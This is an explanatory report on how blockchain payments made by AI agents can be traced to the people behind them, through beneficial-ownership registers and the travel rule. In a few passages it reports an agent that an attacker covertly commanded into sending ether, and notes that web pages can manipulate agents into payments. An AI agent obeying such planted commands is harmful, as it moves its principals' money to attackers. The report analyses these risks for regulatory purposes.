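# Attributing AI agents' blockchain transactions to the people who deploy them: what beneficial-ownership and travel-rule regimes can offer

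## How an AI agent comes to sign a blockchain transaction

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. Some agents can now move money on public blockchains, which are ledgers kept jointly by many computers and readable by anyone. A blockchain records which account sent what to which other account, but it has no field for the person behind an account. When an agent sends the money, several people may fit that description. Attribution here means linking a transaction to the persons who intended it, executed it and benefited from it. Whether any of them is legally liable is a separate question.

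Anti-money-laundering law has two ways of finding the person behind a payment. Beneficial-ownership rules identify the people who own or control companies. The travel rule requires financial firms to pass on the names of a transfer's sender and receiver. When software signs a transaction, how far either rule can help identify the person behind it depends on how the software comes to sign.

### Keys, addresses and signatures

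A blockchain account begins with a private key, which is a very large secret number. Wallet software uses it to compute a public key, then uses the public key to compute a shorter string called the address, which works like an account number. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchain networks, the private key is 32 bytes long and the address is 20, according to Nethereum's programming guide *Signing & Key Management*. It is practically impossible to work out the private key from the address, so an account holder can share the address without revealing the key.

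To send money, the wallet software uses the private key and the details of the transfer to produce a signature. Every computer on the network can check, using only public information, that the signature matches the address and that nobody changed the details after signing. If the signature is valid and the account holds enough money, the transfer goes through and no one can reverse it.

A valid signature proves that someone or something used an account's private key, but it doesn't identify who or what did. The owner, a thief, an employee and a program would all produce equally valid signatures. Opening an ordinary account is free, and the Ethereum project's introductory page, *Ethereum accounts*, explains that anyone with the private key controls it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds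 it can spend the account's funds.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to open accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification as one of the characteristic features of cryptocurrency. The amounts and addresses in a transfer are still public, but the identities behind the addresses are not. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) calls such addresses pseudonymous. An investigator can follow money from address to address and may get a name if it reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identity.

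A wallet is the software or service that keeps keys and signs transactions with them. A service provider holds the keys to a hosted wallet, while the holder of a self-hosted wallet, which some sources call "unhosted", keeps their own. A smart account runs on code that can enforce rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement for several signers. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Its issuer can often freeze the tokens at an address without knowing whose address it is. Allen and colleagues note that the two large issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask.

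### The parties behind one agent

In a hypothetical case, Mara wants a return on her savings and instructs an agent run by a company called Delta Ltd. Mara is the user, who gives the agent its task and the money. Delta is the deployer, which starts the agent and configures it by deciding which tools it may call and what standing instructions it gets.

Delta probably did not build the AI model. A model developer trained it, and a model host, which may be the same firm or a cloud company, runs it and answers the agent's requests. A wallet or signing service may hold the key. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, also includes the suppliers of the agent's data and tools, and the counterparty, which may itself be an agent. One person can fill most of these roles. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model on a home computer, with a self-hosted wallet and personal savings, is the user, deployer,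 host and keyholder.

Each of these parties holds different records. The model host has the text the agent sent to the model but usually has no reason to know address A, from which Mara's money will move. A wallet service knows the address but may never see Mara's request. Delta is best placed to link the request to the address, if it keeps logs.

In law, a principal is the person on whose behalf another acts, and Gong holds that the principal remains a human being or an institution no matter how much of the work software does. Using agents changes the detail that a record must carry. A bank asks whether an account has authority to act, but one account may host several agents with different permissions, and one agent may act for different principals. Knowing the account holder can therefore leave open which agent acted, under which mandate and for whom. If Delta pools its customers' money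 at a single address, an investigator can trace that address at best to Delta, and needs Delta's books to identify Mara.

### Four ways to give an agent signing power

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses an account at a provider, whose system signs transactions at the agent's request. *Wallet setup*, part of the documentation for Base, a blockchain that the exchange company Coinbase started, lists several such accounts for developers. With Bankr, the developer opens a dedicated account and generates an API key, a password that lets one program send instructions to another. With Coinbase's own agent wallet, the agent logs in with an emailed one-time code, and the private keys stay on Coinbase's infrastructure. A provider that has only an email address may know little about the person who opened the account.

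Provider accounts can also make the public record harder to interpret. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that some platforms hold the wallets of all their users' agents and fund them from a single treasury. On the blockchain, a thousand customers of such a platform look much like one operator with a thousand wallets.

Other services apply a set of rules between the agent's request and the signature. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a key that exists as two shares, both of which are needed to sign and neither of which the agent sees. The user keeps custody, and Circle checks every transfer against its sanctions controls before it goes to the network. Elsewhere, Circle's documentation explains that the user can set transfer limits, a list of permitted recipients and a list of forbidden contracts for each wallet. Coinbase's wallets keep keys in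 a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can create and use a key without letting even the machine's operator read it. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* promises that unencrypted keys are never exposed, "not even to Coinbase". These are the companies' own descriptions of their products. The provider of a plain account may also add limits of its own, so the distinction between such an account and these services is not sharp.

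A smart account puts the rules on the blockchain. Mara could keep a master key and give the agent a temporary one that may spend up to 500 dollars a day, in one named token, until Friday. This is delegation, which gives the agent limited authority to act or sign. In some systems, the agent may pass part of that authority to another agent. Alqithami traces the approach to standards that separate the authority to make a transaction from ownership of the key. Nethereum lists a newer standard that lets an ordinary account temporarily use a smart account's code. The code will block a payment over the limit, but Gong observes that it cannot detect whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent into making a payment within the limit.

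Finally, a developer can set up an agent so that only its own software can use the key. The software creates the key inside a trusted execution environment, and the key never leaves, so neither Mara nor Delta could sign in the agent's place. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, and the Oasis blockchain network that lets developers deploy agents in such environments.

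Anyone reading the ledger can recognise a smart account, because its code is public. The other three arrangements, when they use an ordinary account, all produce an ordinary signature. A reader cannot tell from the signature whether it came from a provider's server, a sealed processor or Mara tapping a button on her phone.

### What agents do on-chain in 2026

Agents pay for services, trade, and launch tokens. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough picture of the mix. It covers transactions sent between January and the start of August 2026 by 605 wallets linked to entries in a public registry of agents. Of these wallets, 445 were active, and together they sent 87,359 transactions. Trades on blockchain exchanges made up 15 per cent, transfers of tokens 12 per cent, transfers of a network's own currency 11 per cent, and approvals, which let another address spend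 one's tokens, 9 per cent. Most of the rest, 52 per cent of the total, could not be classified. Some of the transactions may have been made by people rather than agents, because the study used the registered owner's address where the registry named no separate wallet for an agent.

Token launches are harder to count. Marino and Juels mention an ElizaOS agent advertised as issuing meme tokens (coins whose value depends on a joke or trend), managing their market and running the publicity.

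Researchers have measured payments for services better than agents' other transactions, because much of this activity runs through one protocol, x402. A program requests something from a website, such as a data feed. The website returns a price, the program signs an authorisation for that amount in stablecoin, and a go-between called the facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The record is awkward to read because the transaction's sender address is the facilitator's, while the payer is whoever signed the authorisation, and an operator with thousands of wallets may be behind that payer.

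Ling and colleagues counted every x402 payment they could identify on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. There were 136.7 million, worth 44.1 million dollars, or about 32 cents each. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported a similar count from the analytics firm Chainalysis, 138 million payments on Base. But the count is close to worthless as a measure of use, because facilitators pay the fees and anyone can generate payments at almost no cost. Wallets paying themselves, or paying round a closed loop, accounted for 21 per cent of the payments and 54 per cent of the value, which leaves at most 20.3 million dollars that was not provably manufactured. A further 64 per cent of the payments passed between wallets in the same linked cluster. Of the 20.3 million dollars, the researchers could trace only 187,861 dollars to a named service with no visible link to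 the payer.

The best available estimate of scale ranges from under 0.2 million to about 20 million dollars over nine months. It covers one protocol, x402, on one blockchain and excludes trading and token launches. It also includes genuine payments by any payer, since a simple script can use x402 as easily as an agent can. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for TRM Labs, a firm that sells compliance tools, Hodge (2026) tried to isolate the agents' payments. Hodge screened out self-payments and other suspicious flows across three blockchains, then applied one lenient and one strict test of agent-like behaviour to the remaining 25.6 million dollars. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that sum appeared to come from agents. Even the lenient test classes a payer who repeats one fixed price as a script, so it would miss an agent that buys the same thing every day.

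Agent registries do not resolve the question either. In the registry that Jin and colleagues used, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classed 49.5 per cent of registrations as empty, 47.0 per cent as inert copies of a template and 0.9 per cent as genuine. The amounts that agents can be shown to spend on services are therefore small. For attribution, it matters more that researchers with access to the entire ledger could not tell which payments came from agents.

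### Intention, execution and benefit

When Mara pays a builder through her bank's app, she decides on the payment, orders it and benefits from it. The bank identified her when she opened the account. Marino and Juels call banks a chokepoint because ordinary money mostly has to pass through institutions that must know their customers. Usually the same identified customer intends a bank transfer, executes it and benefits from it, so nobody needs to ask about the three roles separately. Exceptions include clerks who pay from their employers' accounts and front men who hold accounts for others.

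An AI agent can sign a transaction that the people who deployed it did not intend. Marino and Juels report two cases. An agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody 100 dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. Another, AIxbt, sent about 100,000 dollars' worth of ether to an attacker who had covertly given it a command. The agents' accounts authorised both transfers in the normal way, but it is hard to believe that anyone who had set up either agent wanted the result. In the second case, the attacker, a stranger who never held the key, intended the payment and gained from it.

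Suppose Mara's agent, looking for a return on her savings, sends 5,000 units of a dollar stablecoin from address A to address B. Neither Mara nor Delta knows who controls B.

| Question | What the blockchain shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What moved? | 5,000 units of the stablecoin, the time, the fee and the address that paid it | The purpose of the transfer |
| Who sent it? | Address A and a valid authorisation | Mara, Delta, and whether a person, a script or an AI agent started the signing |
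| Whose money was it? | Earlier transfers into A | Whether A holds Mara's savings alone or those of many customers |
| Who chose B? | Nothing | Mara's instruction, Delta's configuration, the model's output and whatever the agent had read |
| Who received it? | Address B, any code that runs there, and its other transfers | The person or firm in control of B |
| Who gained? | Any later transfers out of B | Who owns the addresses they reach, and any agreement about returns and fees |

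Mara intended to earn a return, but it is much less clear that she intended this transfer, which she never saw. Delta's software assembled the transaction, but a wallet service may have signed it. Mara stands to gain if B belongs to an honest lending service, and so does Delta if it takes a fee. But the blockchain entry would be the same if B belonged to a fraudster, who would then be the one to gain. If the missing facts exist anywhere, they are in private records: Mara's messages to the agent, Delta's logs, a wallet service's customer file, and any information someone collected from the holder of B.

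## What beneficial-ownership rules find out, and how well

Suppose a wallet service's files show that address A belongs to Delta Ltd, the firm that runs Mara's agent. An investigator who reads those files learns the company's name but not the name of any person. Beneficial-ownership rules are meant to identify the people who own or control any company, including one that runs AI agents.

### Who counts as a beneficial owner

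The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international anti-money-laundering standards in *The FATF Recommendations* (FATF, 2012), last updated in June 2026. Countries implement them through their own legislation, with some room to adapt them. Recommendation 10 covers the checks that financial firms make on customers, Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons, and Recommendation 25 covers trusts.

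FATF's glossary defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who "ultimately owns or controls a customer", or the natural person "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted". One customer may have several beneficial owners. A natural person is a human being, so neither Delta nor its agent can be a beneficial owner, however many decisions the agent makes. "Ultimately" means that the search continues through any companies in between. If another company holds Delta's shares, that company is Delta's legal owner, and the search moves on to the people behind it.

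FATF's notes to Recommendation 10 lay down an order of search, which practitioners call a cascade:

1. Look for people with a controlling ownership interest, usually by asking who holds more than a set percentage of the shares.
2. If nobody does, or if there is doubt that the main shareholder is really in charge, look for people who control the company by other means, such as a right to appoint its directors.
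3. If that search also fails, record the senior manager.

The last step nearly always yields a name, because somebody manages the company, at least on paper. But that manager may be an employee with no stake in the business, or a professional paid to be listed as the manager of hundreds of companies. The name means little unless the record also shows which step produced it.

FATF lets each country set the threshold for its ownership test according to its own risks, up to a maximum of 25 per cent. Many countries have chosen the maximum.

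### Four owners and a 25 per cent threshold

Suppose Delta has issued 100 shares with one vote each. A second company, Harbour Holdings, holds 60 of them, and Priya and Tom hold 20 each. Anna owns 50 per cent of Harbour, Boris 30 per cent and Priya 20 per cent. A person's total stake in Delta is their indirect stake, calculated by multiplying the percentages along the chain, plus any shares they hold directly.

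| Person | Direct stake in Delta | Stake through Harbour | Total | At least 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | none | 50% of 60% = 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Boris | none | 30% of 60% = 18% | 18% | No |
| Priya | 20% | 20% of 60% = 12% | 32% | Yes |
| Tom | 20% | none | 20% | No |

The test identifies Anna, although she is not on Delta's own list of shareholders, but misses Boris. Priya is easy to overlook because she holds 20 per cent of each company, and only someone with both shareholder lists would discover that she is Delta's largest owner. For this reason, Andres Knobel, a beneficial-ownership researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, argues that nobody can verify a beneficial owner without seeing the shareholders at every layer.

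Suppose that Boris has a private agreement with Anna and Priya that lets him appoint Harbour's directors. Harbour casts 60 of Delta's 100 votes, so Boris controls Delta even though his interest is only 18 per cent. The second step of the cascade should identify him, but shareholder lists don't show private agreements. Unless one of the three discloses it, the record will name Anna and Priya but not Boris.

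The answer also depends on how a country counts indirect stakes. British law counts one only if the person has a majority stake in the company in between. Anna has exactly half of Harbour, so under the British rule none of the four would qualify through shares. If Harbour were a British company, Delta would enter Harbour on the register instead, and a reader would have to look up Harbour's own entry to look for the people behind it.

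People who know the threshold is 25 per cent can stay below it, for example by dividing a company among five holders with 20 per cent each. Knobel also describes a company in which two shareholders with 49.5 per cent each are in dispute, so a third with 1 per cent decides every vote. A small stake in a very profitable company may matter to a tax authority or a creditor even if it gives no control. Knobel recommends that authorities treat companies that report no beneficial owner as high-risk and identify all their shareholders.

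### Trusts, and companies with nobody in the chain

In a trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to another (the trustee) to manage for the benefit of others. A trust has no shares, so a shareholding threshold can't apply. Recommendation 25 therefore calls for identifying people by role: the settlor, the trustee, any protector who supervises the trustee, the beneficiaries, and anyone else with ultimate control. FATF revised the recommendation in February 2023 and published *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* in 2024.

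It is not always clear what counts as a trust. In Italy, trust companies manage clients' property under a mandate that leaves ownership with the client. Several of these companies objected when Italy required them to disclose beneficial owners, but on 21 May 2026 the EU's highest court decided that Italy could treat such mandates like trusts (*Anti-money laundering*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Delta also manages a client's money under instructions, but the judgment concerned Italian trust companies and does not make every firm that manages clients' money a trustee.

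Some ownership structures appear to contain no people. The Tax Justice Network gives an example of circular ownership in which John sets up Company A, A sets up and owns Company B, and John then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other. John still signs the contracts and runs the bank accounts, so he is the beneficial owner through control, but finding him requires looking beyond the share lists.

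The same article considers companies run by AI systems. If a program follows fixed rules, such as buying gold below a certain price, the person who set the rules is still in control. But if the system acts with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers cannot predict, the article argues that a founder without technical knowledge would have no real influence over decisions and could not reasonably count as an owner by control. This standard seems too strict. Shareholders cannot predict what a human chief executive will decide either, and the law treats them as in control because they can dismiss the executive. A founder who can switch the agent off or take back the company's money is in a similar position. The article's argument is stronger where nobody can do either, or where an agent sets up a company that its user never asked for. The network's remedy is to count people who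 benefit from a company among its owners, as Colombia already does.

### Registers and customer checks

Authorities get ownership information through two channels. Companies report their beneficial owners to a government register, and banks and other firms collect the same information from their customers. Anti-money-laundering law requires these firms, known as obliged entities, to identify customers, keep records and report suspicions.

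FATF strengthened Recommendation 24 in March 2022. According to *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (FATF, 2023), countries must now give their authorities access to "adequate, accurate and up-to-date" information on companies' true owners. A country needs a register or an equally efficient mechanism, and companies must also keep the information themselves.

Recommendation 10 governs customer due diligence, the checks that obliged entities make on their customers. A firm carries out these checks when it takes on a customer, when someone makes a large one-off transaction, and when it suspects money laundering or doubts the customer information it holds. It identifies the customer and any beneficial owners, and finds out the purpose of the relationship. Afterwards it watches for transactions that do not fit what it has learned.

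Firms must also take reasonable measures to verify a beneficial owner's identity, but this does not establish what the person owns. A bank that examines Anna's passport can confirm her identity, but not that she owns 30 per cent of Delta. American rules let a bank rely on the company's own statement of who its owners are, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement.

In principle, each channel can correct the other. The EU's new rules require obliged entities to report discrepancies between their files and the register within 14 days. But Delta may be the source of both records, and if it gives the register and its bank the same false name, there will be no discrepancy to report.

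### From a company's owners to a single transaction

Both channels produce a standing link between a company and certain people. Delta's register entry would name Anna and Priya on the day of the transfer to address B, and it would name them even if Delta had sent nothing. Either woman could be listed without knowing that Mara exists or that Delta runs agents. The entry doesn't record who configured the agent, what Mara asked for, or why the agent chose B.

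The regime comes closest to identifying who benefits. Anna and Priya are entitled to a share of Delta's profits, including any fee from Mara, but the register records only their stakes, not the money they receive. Also, the 5,000 units came from the savings of Mara, who owns no part of Delta.

FATF's definition covers Mara because Delta conducts the transaction on her behalf. A bank or exchange that holds an account for Delta could learn of her by asking whose money passes through the account. A company register would not identify her, since it lists only the people who own or control the company. If Mara ran the agent herself with a self-hosted wallet, there would be no company whose owners could be traced and perhaps no obliged entity to ask. For DeFi arrangements, which are financial services delivered by blockchain programs, FATF has a separate test of whether anyone has "control or sufficient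 influence".

The search also has to start from a company's name. Registers do not list blockchain addresses, so an investigator who has only address A cannot search them until other evidence connects A to Delta.

### The European registers and who may read them

EU countries are moving from national laws based on directives to a single regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable from July 2027. Under the older rules, a person generally had to hold more than 25 per cent of a company to count as an owner. The regulation lowers the threshold to 25 per cent or more, so it covers all four owners of a company split into equal quarters. It also allows a lower threshold for riskier kinds of company and prescribes the multiplication and addition used for Delta above.

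Its treatment of control matters more, because it requires companies and obliged entities to look for control alongside ownership, even if they have already found someone with 25 per cent. In Delta's case, finding Anna and Priya would no longer justify stopping before the search reached Boris. If the search finds nobody, the firm must record that and list the senior managers as managers rather than owners.

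A 2018 directive opened the registers to everyone, but on 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice struck that provision down in a Luxembourg case about the right to privacy, as Pearson (2022) reported in *EU Court of Justice delivers blow to beneficial ownership transparency*. Authorities and obliged entities kept their access. Other people, including journalists, now have to show a legitimate interest, meaning a reason connected with fighting money laundering or related crime.

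Two judgments in 2026 confirmed this approach. In the Italian case in May, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that access based on legitimate interest is compatible with privacy rights. The Tax Justice Network's *Finally the European Court of Justice cracks down on trusts* (2026) welcomed the result but noted that it did not undo the 2022 ruling.

The September judgment went further, because it concerned ordinary lists of shareholders. Latvia had put the names, identity numbers and holdings of all shareholders in public limited companies online, where anyone could download them in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) holds that EU law does not allow such unconditional publication, even to prevent money laundering. The court found a serious interference with privacy, because strangers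 could use the data to build a picture of someone's wealth. It considered limiting access to people with a legitimate interest a less harmful way to achieve the same aim.

Knobel replies that the alternative does not work in practice. He cites a 2025 finding by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, that access of this kind was not working properly in most EU countries. Argentina's commercial registry introduced a similar condition while a former vice-president was under investigation, then decided that journalists and legislators looking into the matter had no legitimate interest. But these are administrative failures, and the court expressly refused to let practical difficulties decide a question of rights. EU countries are now putting into national law a new directive that should make access easier for journalists and campaigners, though it is too early to know whether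 it will.

The rulings change little for police investigating Delta, because they can still read the register. But a researcher who spots a suspicious group of agent wallets must now apply for access to find out who owns the company behind them.

### The American register after August 2026

The United States built a national register of beneficial owners and then exempted nearly every company from it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create the register, which was for law enforcement and closed to the general public. It covered anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a company or had substantial control over it. About 32 million companies originally had to report, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown. Reporting began in January 2024.

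In March 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. A company formed in Delaware therefore has nothing to report, even if all its owners live abroad. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The exemption left about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, roughly one in 1,600 of the companies originally covered. These companies need not report owners who are "US persons".

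FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds on American companies and individuals. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury secretary Scott Bessent defended the rule, saying it would relieve millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. Compliance experts disagree in Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026), which reports that financial advisers face growing gaps in the information they use to check clients.

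On 16 December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Act against a constitutional challenge because the Act "facially regulates economic activity" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*, 2025). The court also found no unreasonable search, Holland & Knight (2025) reported. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two further challenges, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The register is nearly empty because the Treasury chose to exempt companies, not because Congress lacked the power to require reports. A future administration could reverse the exemption but could not recover the deleted records.

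Twenty-one attorneys general, including Delaware's, sued on 27 October 2026 to stop the exemption and the deletion. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), they argue that FinCEN broke the Act, skipped required steps, and is about to destroy records that may contain evidence of unsolved crimes. FinCEN expects to finish the deletion by February 2027, so a court order after that may come too late to save the records.

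For most American companies, the only remaining checks are those by financial firms. Under a 2016 FinCEN rule, a bank opening an account for a company must identify everyone with at least 25 per cent of the equity and one person who manages or controls the company. The rule also covers securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers, but not money services businesses, the class in which American law puts most crypto exchanges. An exchange may ask Delta who its owners are, and many do, but this rule does not require it to.

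On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to loosen one part of the rule and tighten others. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), banks would no longer have to identify the owners again whenever an existing customer opened another account. But they could no longer accept a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number, and the rule would confirm that they may ask about immigration status where other risks justify it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Travis Hill (2026), chairman of the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, expects the flexibility to make checks more effective by letting banks concentrate on the greatest threats. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same details repeatedly. That is fair when the details haven't changed, but repeat checks are also one way banks discover changes.

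### How often the records are right

The best-known test of the rules is a field experiment that Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company, sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, and recorded whether the firms asked for proof of identity. They varied the emails at random. Some came from apparently harmless customers, while others carried signs of corruption or terrorist financing or offered extra money for secrecy.

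In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Offers of extra money made firms less likely to demand certified documents. These percentages do not describe the whole market, because many firms never replied, and some of them may have been refusing the request. Firms that replied might also have asked for more before completing a sale. The experiment took place before most of today's registers existed, so it is best read as evidence of how intermediaries behaved when customers faced few other obstacles.

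Registers brought a different problem, since companies fill in their own entries. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness examined the British register and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. The Tax Justice Network's *EU court returns EU to dark ages of dirty money* cites a 2020 analysis by journalists in which nearly a third of companies on Luxembourg's register had listed fictitious owners. Both figures come from opponents of corporate secrecy, but the larger difficulty is that such studies find only names that look wrong. They miss adults who have agreed to pose as owners, and nobody knows how many of these the registers contain.

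Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and beneficial owners in November 2025. This should remove the infants and invented names, although a real person posing as the owner will still pass. Invented identities may also become harder to detect. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) notes that EU countries must let people form some kinds of company online, that Estonia does it in under two hours, and that AI can fabricate the image of a passport. The article proposes going back to having people appear in person.

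FATF assessors rate both a country's laws and the results they achieve. In April 2022, FATF reported that 52 per cent of assessed countries had the necessary laws and structures on beneficial ownership, but only 9 per cent were effective at preventing the misuse of companies. These ratings are expert judgements of whole countries and don't measure the share of beneficial-ownership entries that are correct. They also predate the stricter Recommendation 24. The IMF's *Unmasking Control*, a guide for governments, also calls effective implementation a challenge for many countries.

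Knobel, who has campaigned for registers for years, concedes that most do not work well, even where the public can read them, and blames a lack of incentives. A company names its directors truthfully because it needs them to sign contracts, and a house buyer wants the land registry to have the right name. A beneficial owner gains nothing from registering, because an unregistered owner can still vote, collect dividends and enjoy limited liability. Knobel would make registration a condition of voting and receiving dividends, and would also make owners liable for a share of the company's debts. The liability proposal would change company law far beyond money laundering. Tying votes and dividends to registration is more modest, and owners would at least lose something by not registering.

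### What investigators get from an incomplete register

Defenders of registers see value in them without claiming that the entries are complete. Maíra Martini of Transparency International, whom Pearson quotes, argues that the more people read a register, the more chances there are to spot connections. For example, journalists could find the false entries in Luxembourg's register only because it was open to them. OCCRP's *The EU Ruling on Ownership Transparency and What It Means for Journalists*, from a network of investigative reporters, relays the concern that closing registers makes it easier for Russian oligarchs to hide wealth in Europe. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the federal database stood to help American police trace dirty money, find stolen assets and uncover bribes.

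These are mostly accounts of how registers can help, written by people who want to keep them. They do not measure how many solved cases would have failed without a register. But even false entries can help investigators. The same false name may appear in the entries for dozens of companies and reveal that they are connected. The police can question someone who has posed as an owner as a witness, and a false filing is often an offence that is easier to prove than the laundering behind it.

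In Delta's case, an entry that named Anna and Priya but missed Boris would still help the investigator, because both women can be made to say who runs the company and where it keeps the agent's logs.

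## What the travel rule records, and how well

The travel rule covers individual payments, unlike company registers. With each transfer, the sender's financial firm must pass both parties' names to the receiver's firm. So if address A or address B belongs to an account at a regulated exchange, an investigator may get a name for the transfer of 5,000 units that Mara's agent made.

### From bank wires to crypto exchanges

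The travel rule began in the United States in the mid-1990s, when the Treasury started to require banks to put the customer's name, address and account number into payment orders of 3,000 dollars or more. Each bank in the chain had to pass these details to the next, and the rule got its name because they travelled with the money. FATF adopted an international version after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and made it Recommendation 16 in 2012. According to FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, the aim is to make basic information on sender and receiver immediately available to police, to the national units that analyse suspicious payments, and to the firms in the chain. The firms need it partly to block payments to people under sanctions.

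Crypto-assets came under the rule in stages. Pocher explains in *Traceability of crypto-asset transfers under the new EU AML/CFT regime* that FATF's first papers on crypto-assets, in 2014 and 2015, covered only the points where people exchange them for ordinary money. In October 2018 FATF extended its standards to virtual asset service providers (VASPs), which are businesses, such as crypto exchanges and hosted-wallet services, that exchange, transfer or safeguard crypto-assets for others. In June 2019 FATF adopted a note setting out their duties, including those under Recommendation 16.

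The European Union put the travel rule into Regulation 2023/1113, which has applied since 30 December 2024. The regulation is specific enough that we can work out, field by field, what a record of Mara's payment would contain.

### A transfer between two exchanges

The travel rule calls the sender of a transfer the originator and the intended recipient the beneficiary. The beneficiary is not necessarily a beneficial owner.

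When a customer of one European exchange wants to send stablecoins to a customer of another, the sender gives the first exchange the recipient's name and blockchain address. The exchange adds the sender's name, blockchain address and account number. It also adds either the sender's postal address, official document number and customer number, or their date and place of birth. For the recipient, the message needs only a name, a blockchain address and any account number. The message should also include any legal entity identifier (a standard code for companies) that the sender has supplied for either party.

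Each exchange has to verify only its own customer. The sending exchange must check the sender's details against a reliable and independent source before it sends anything, though the identity check done when the customer opened the account normally satisfies this. The receiving exchange must check the recipient's details before it releases the money. It can spot a wrong recipient name by comparing the message with its own files, but it cannot spot a false sender name this way if the sending exchange has accepted it.

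The first exchange sends these details through a private channel rather than on the blockchain, either before the blockchain transfer or at the same time. The transfer thus leaves a public record of addresses and amounts and a private record of names, linked by the addresses. Both exchanges must keep the private record for five years, which national law may extend by up to five more, and must give it to anti-money-laundering authorities on request. The regulation gives journalists and researchers no right to see it, even if they can show the kind of legitimate interest that would give them access to a company register.

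Banks send most of their messages through one network, SWIFT, but Pocher finds no equivalent for crypto-assets. The industry has agreed on a common data format but not on a way to deliver the data, and the competing systems mostly cannot exchange messages with one another. As a result, two exchanges that both want to obey the rule may have no shared channel for sending the data. Many of the systems are commercial products, although one, the Travel Rule Protocol, is open-source and free.

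If a message is incomplete or never arrives, the second exchange can refuse to credit its customer, even if it has already received the tokens. The regulation requires it to reject the transfer, return the tokens, or ask for the missing details before releasing them. It must also consider the missing information when deciding whether to report the transfer as suspicious. If the same sending exchange keeps omitting data, the second exchange can begin with warnings and deadlines, but it must restrict or end the relationship if those warnings and deadlines fail. It must also tell the supervisor about the repeated omissions.

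### Mara's payment, recorded three ways

In the original example, neither Mara nor Delta knew who controlled address B. A European exchange could not lawfully make that payment, because it must have the recipient's name before it executes a transfer. The agent could supply a name copied from the website that advertised the investment. Suppose the agent enters "Quay Lending", and B is an address that a second exchange runs for a company of that name. The record then depends on where the 5,000 units started.

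| Field | From Delta's account at an exchange | From Mara's own account at an exchange | From a self-hosted wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator's name | Delta Ltd | Mara | Whatever name Quay gives its exchange |
| Where the money came from | Address A and Delta's account number | Address A and Mara's account number | Address A |
| Other originator details | Delta's business address and company identifiers | Mara's postal address and document number, or her date and place of birth | The same kinds of detail, as far as Quay can supply them |
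| Who must verify the originator | Delta's exchange | Mara's exchange | In principle, nobody |
| Beneficiary's name | Quay Lending | Quay Lending | Quay Lending |
| Who must verify the beneficiary | Quay's exchange | Quay's exchange | Quay's exchange |
| Who or what chose the payment | No such field | No such field | No such field |

The first record leaves out Mara. The regulation defines the originator as the person who holds an account or address and "allows" a transfer from it, and here that is Delta. If Delta invests for a thousand customers through this account, their payments and Delta's own will all carry Delta's name. Even if Delta's exchange has learned of Mara through its customer checks, the travel-rule message has no field for her, so Quay's exchange will not learn of her.

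The second record leaves out Delta. This is a smaller loss for an investigator, who can find Mara and ask her which service she used. The risk is that someone reads the record as evidence that Mara chose a payment she never saw. AIxbt is an agent that an attacker tricked into sending ether. If it had been using an account at a European exchange, the message would have named the account holder as originator. The message could have named the attacker only as beneficiary, and only if the ether went to an account that another exchange had opened in the attacker's name.

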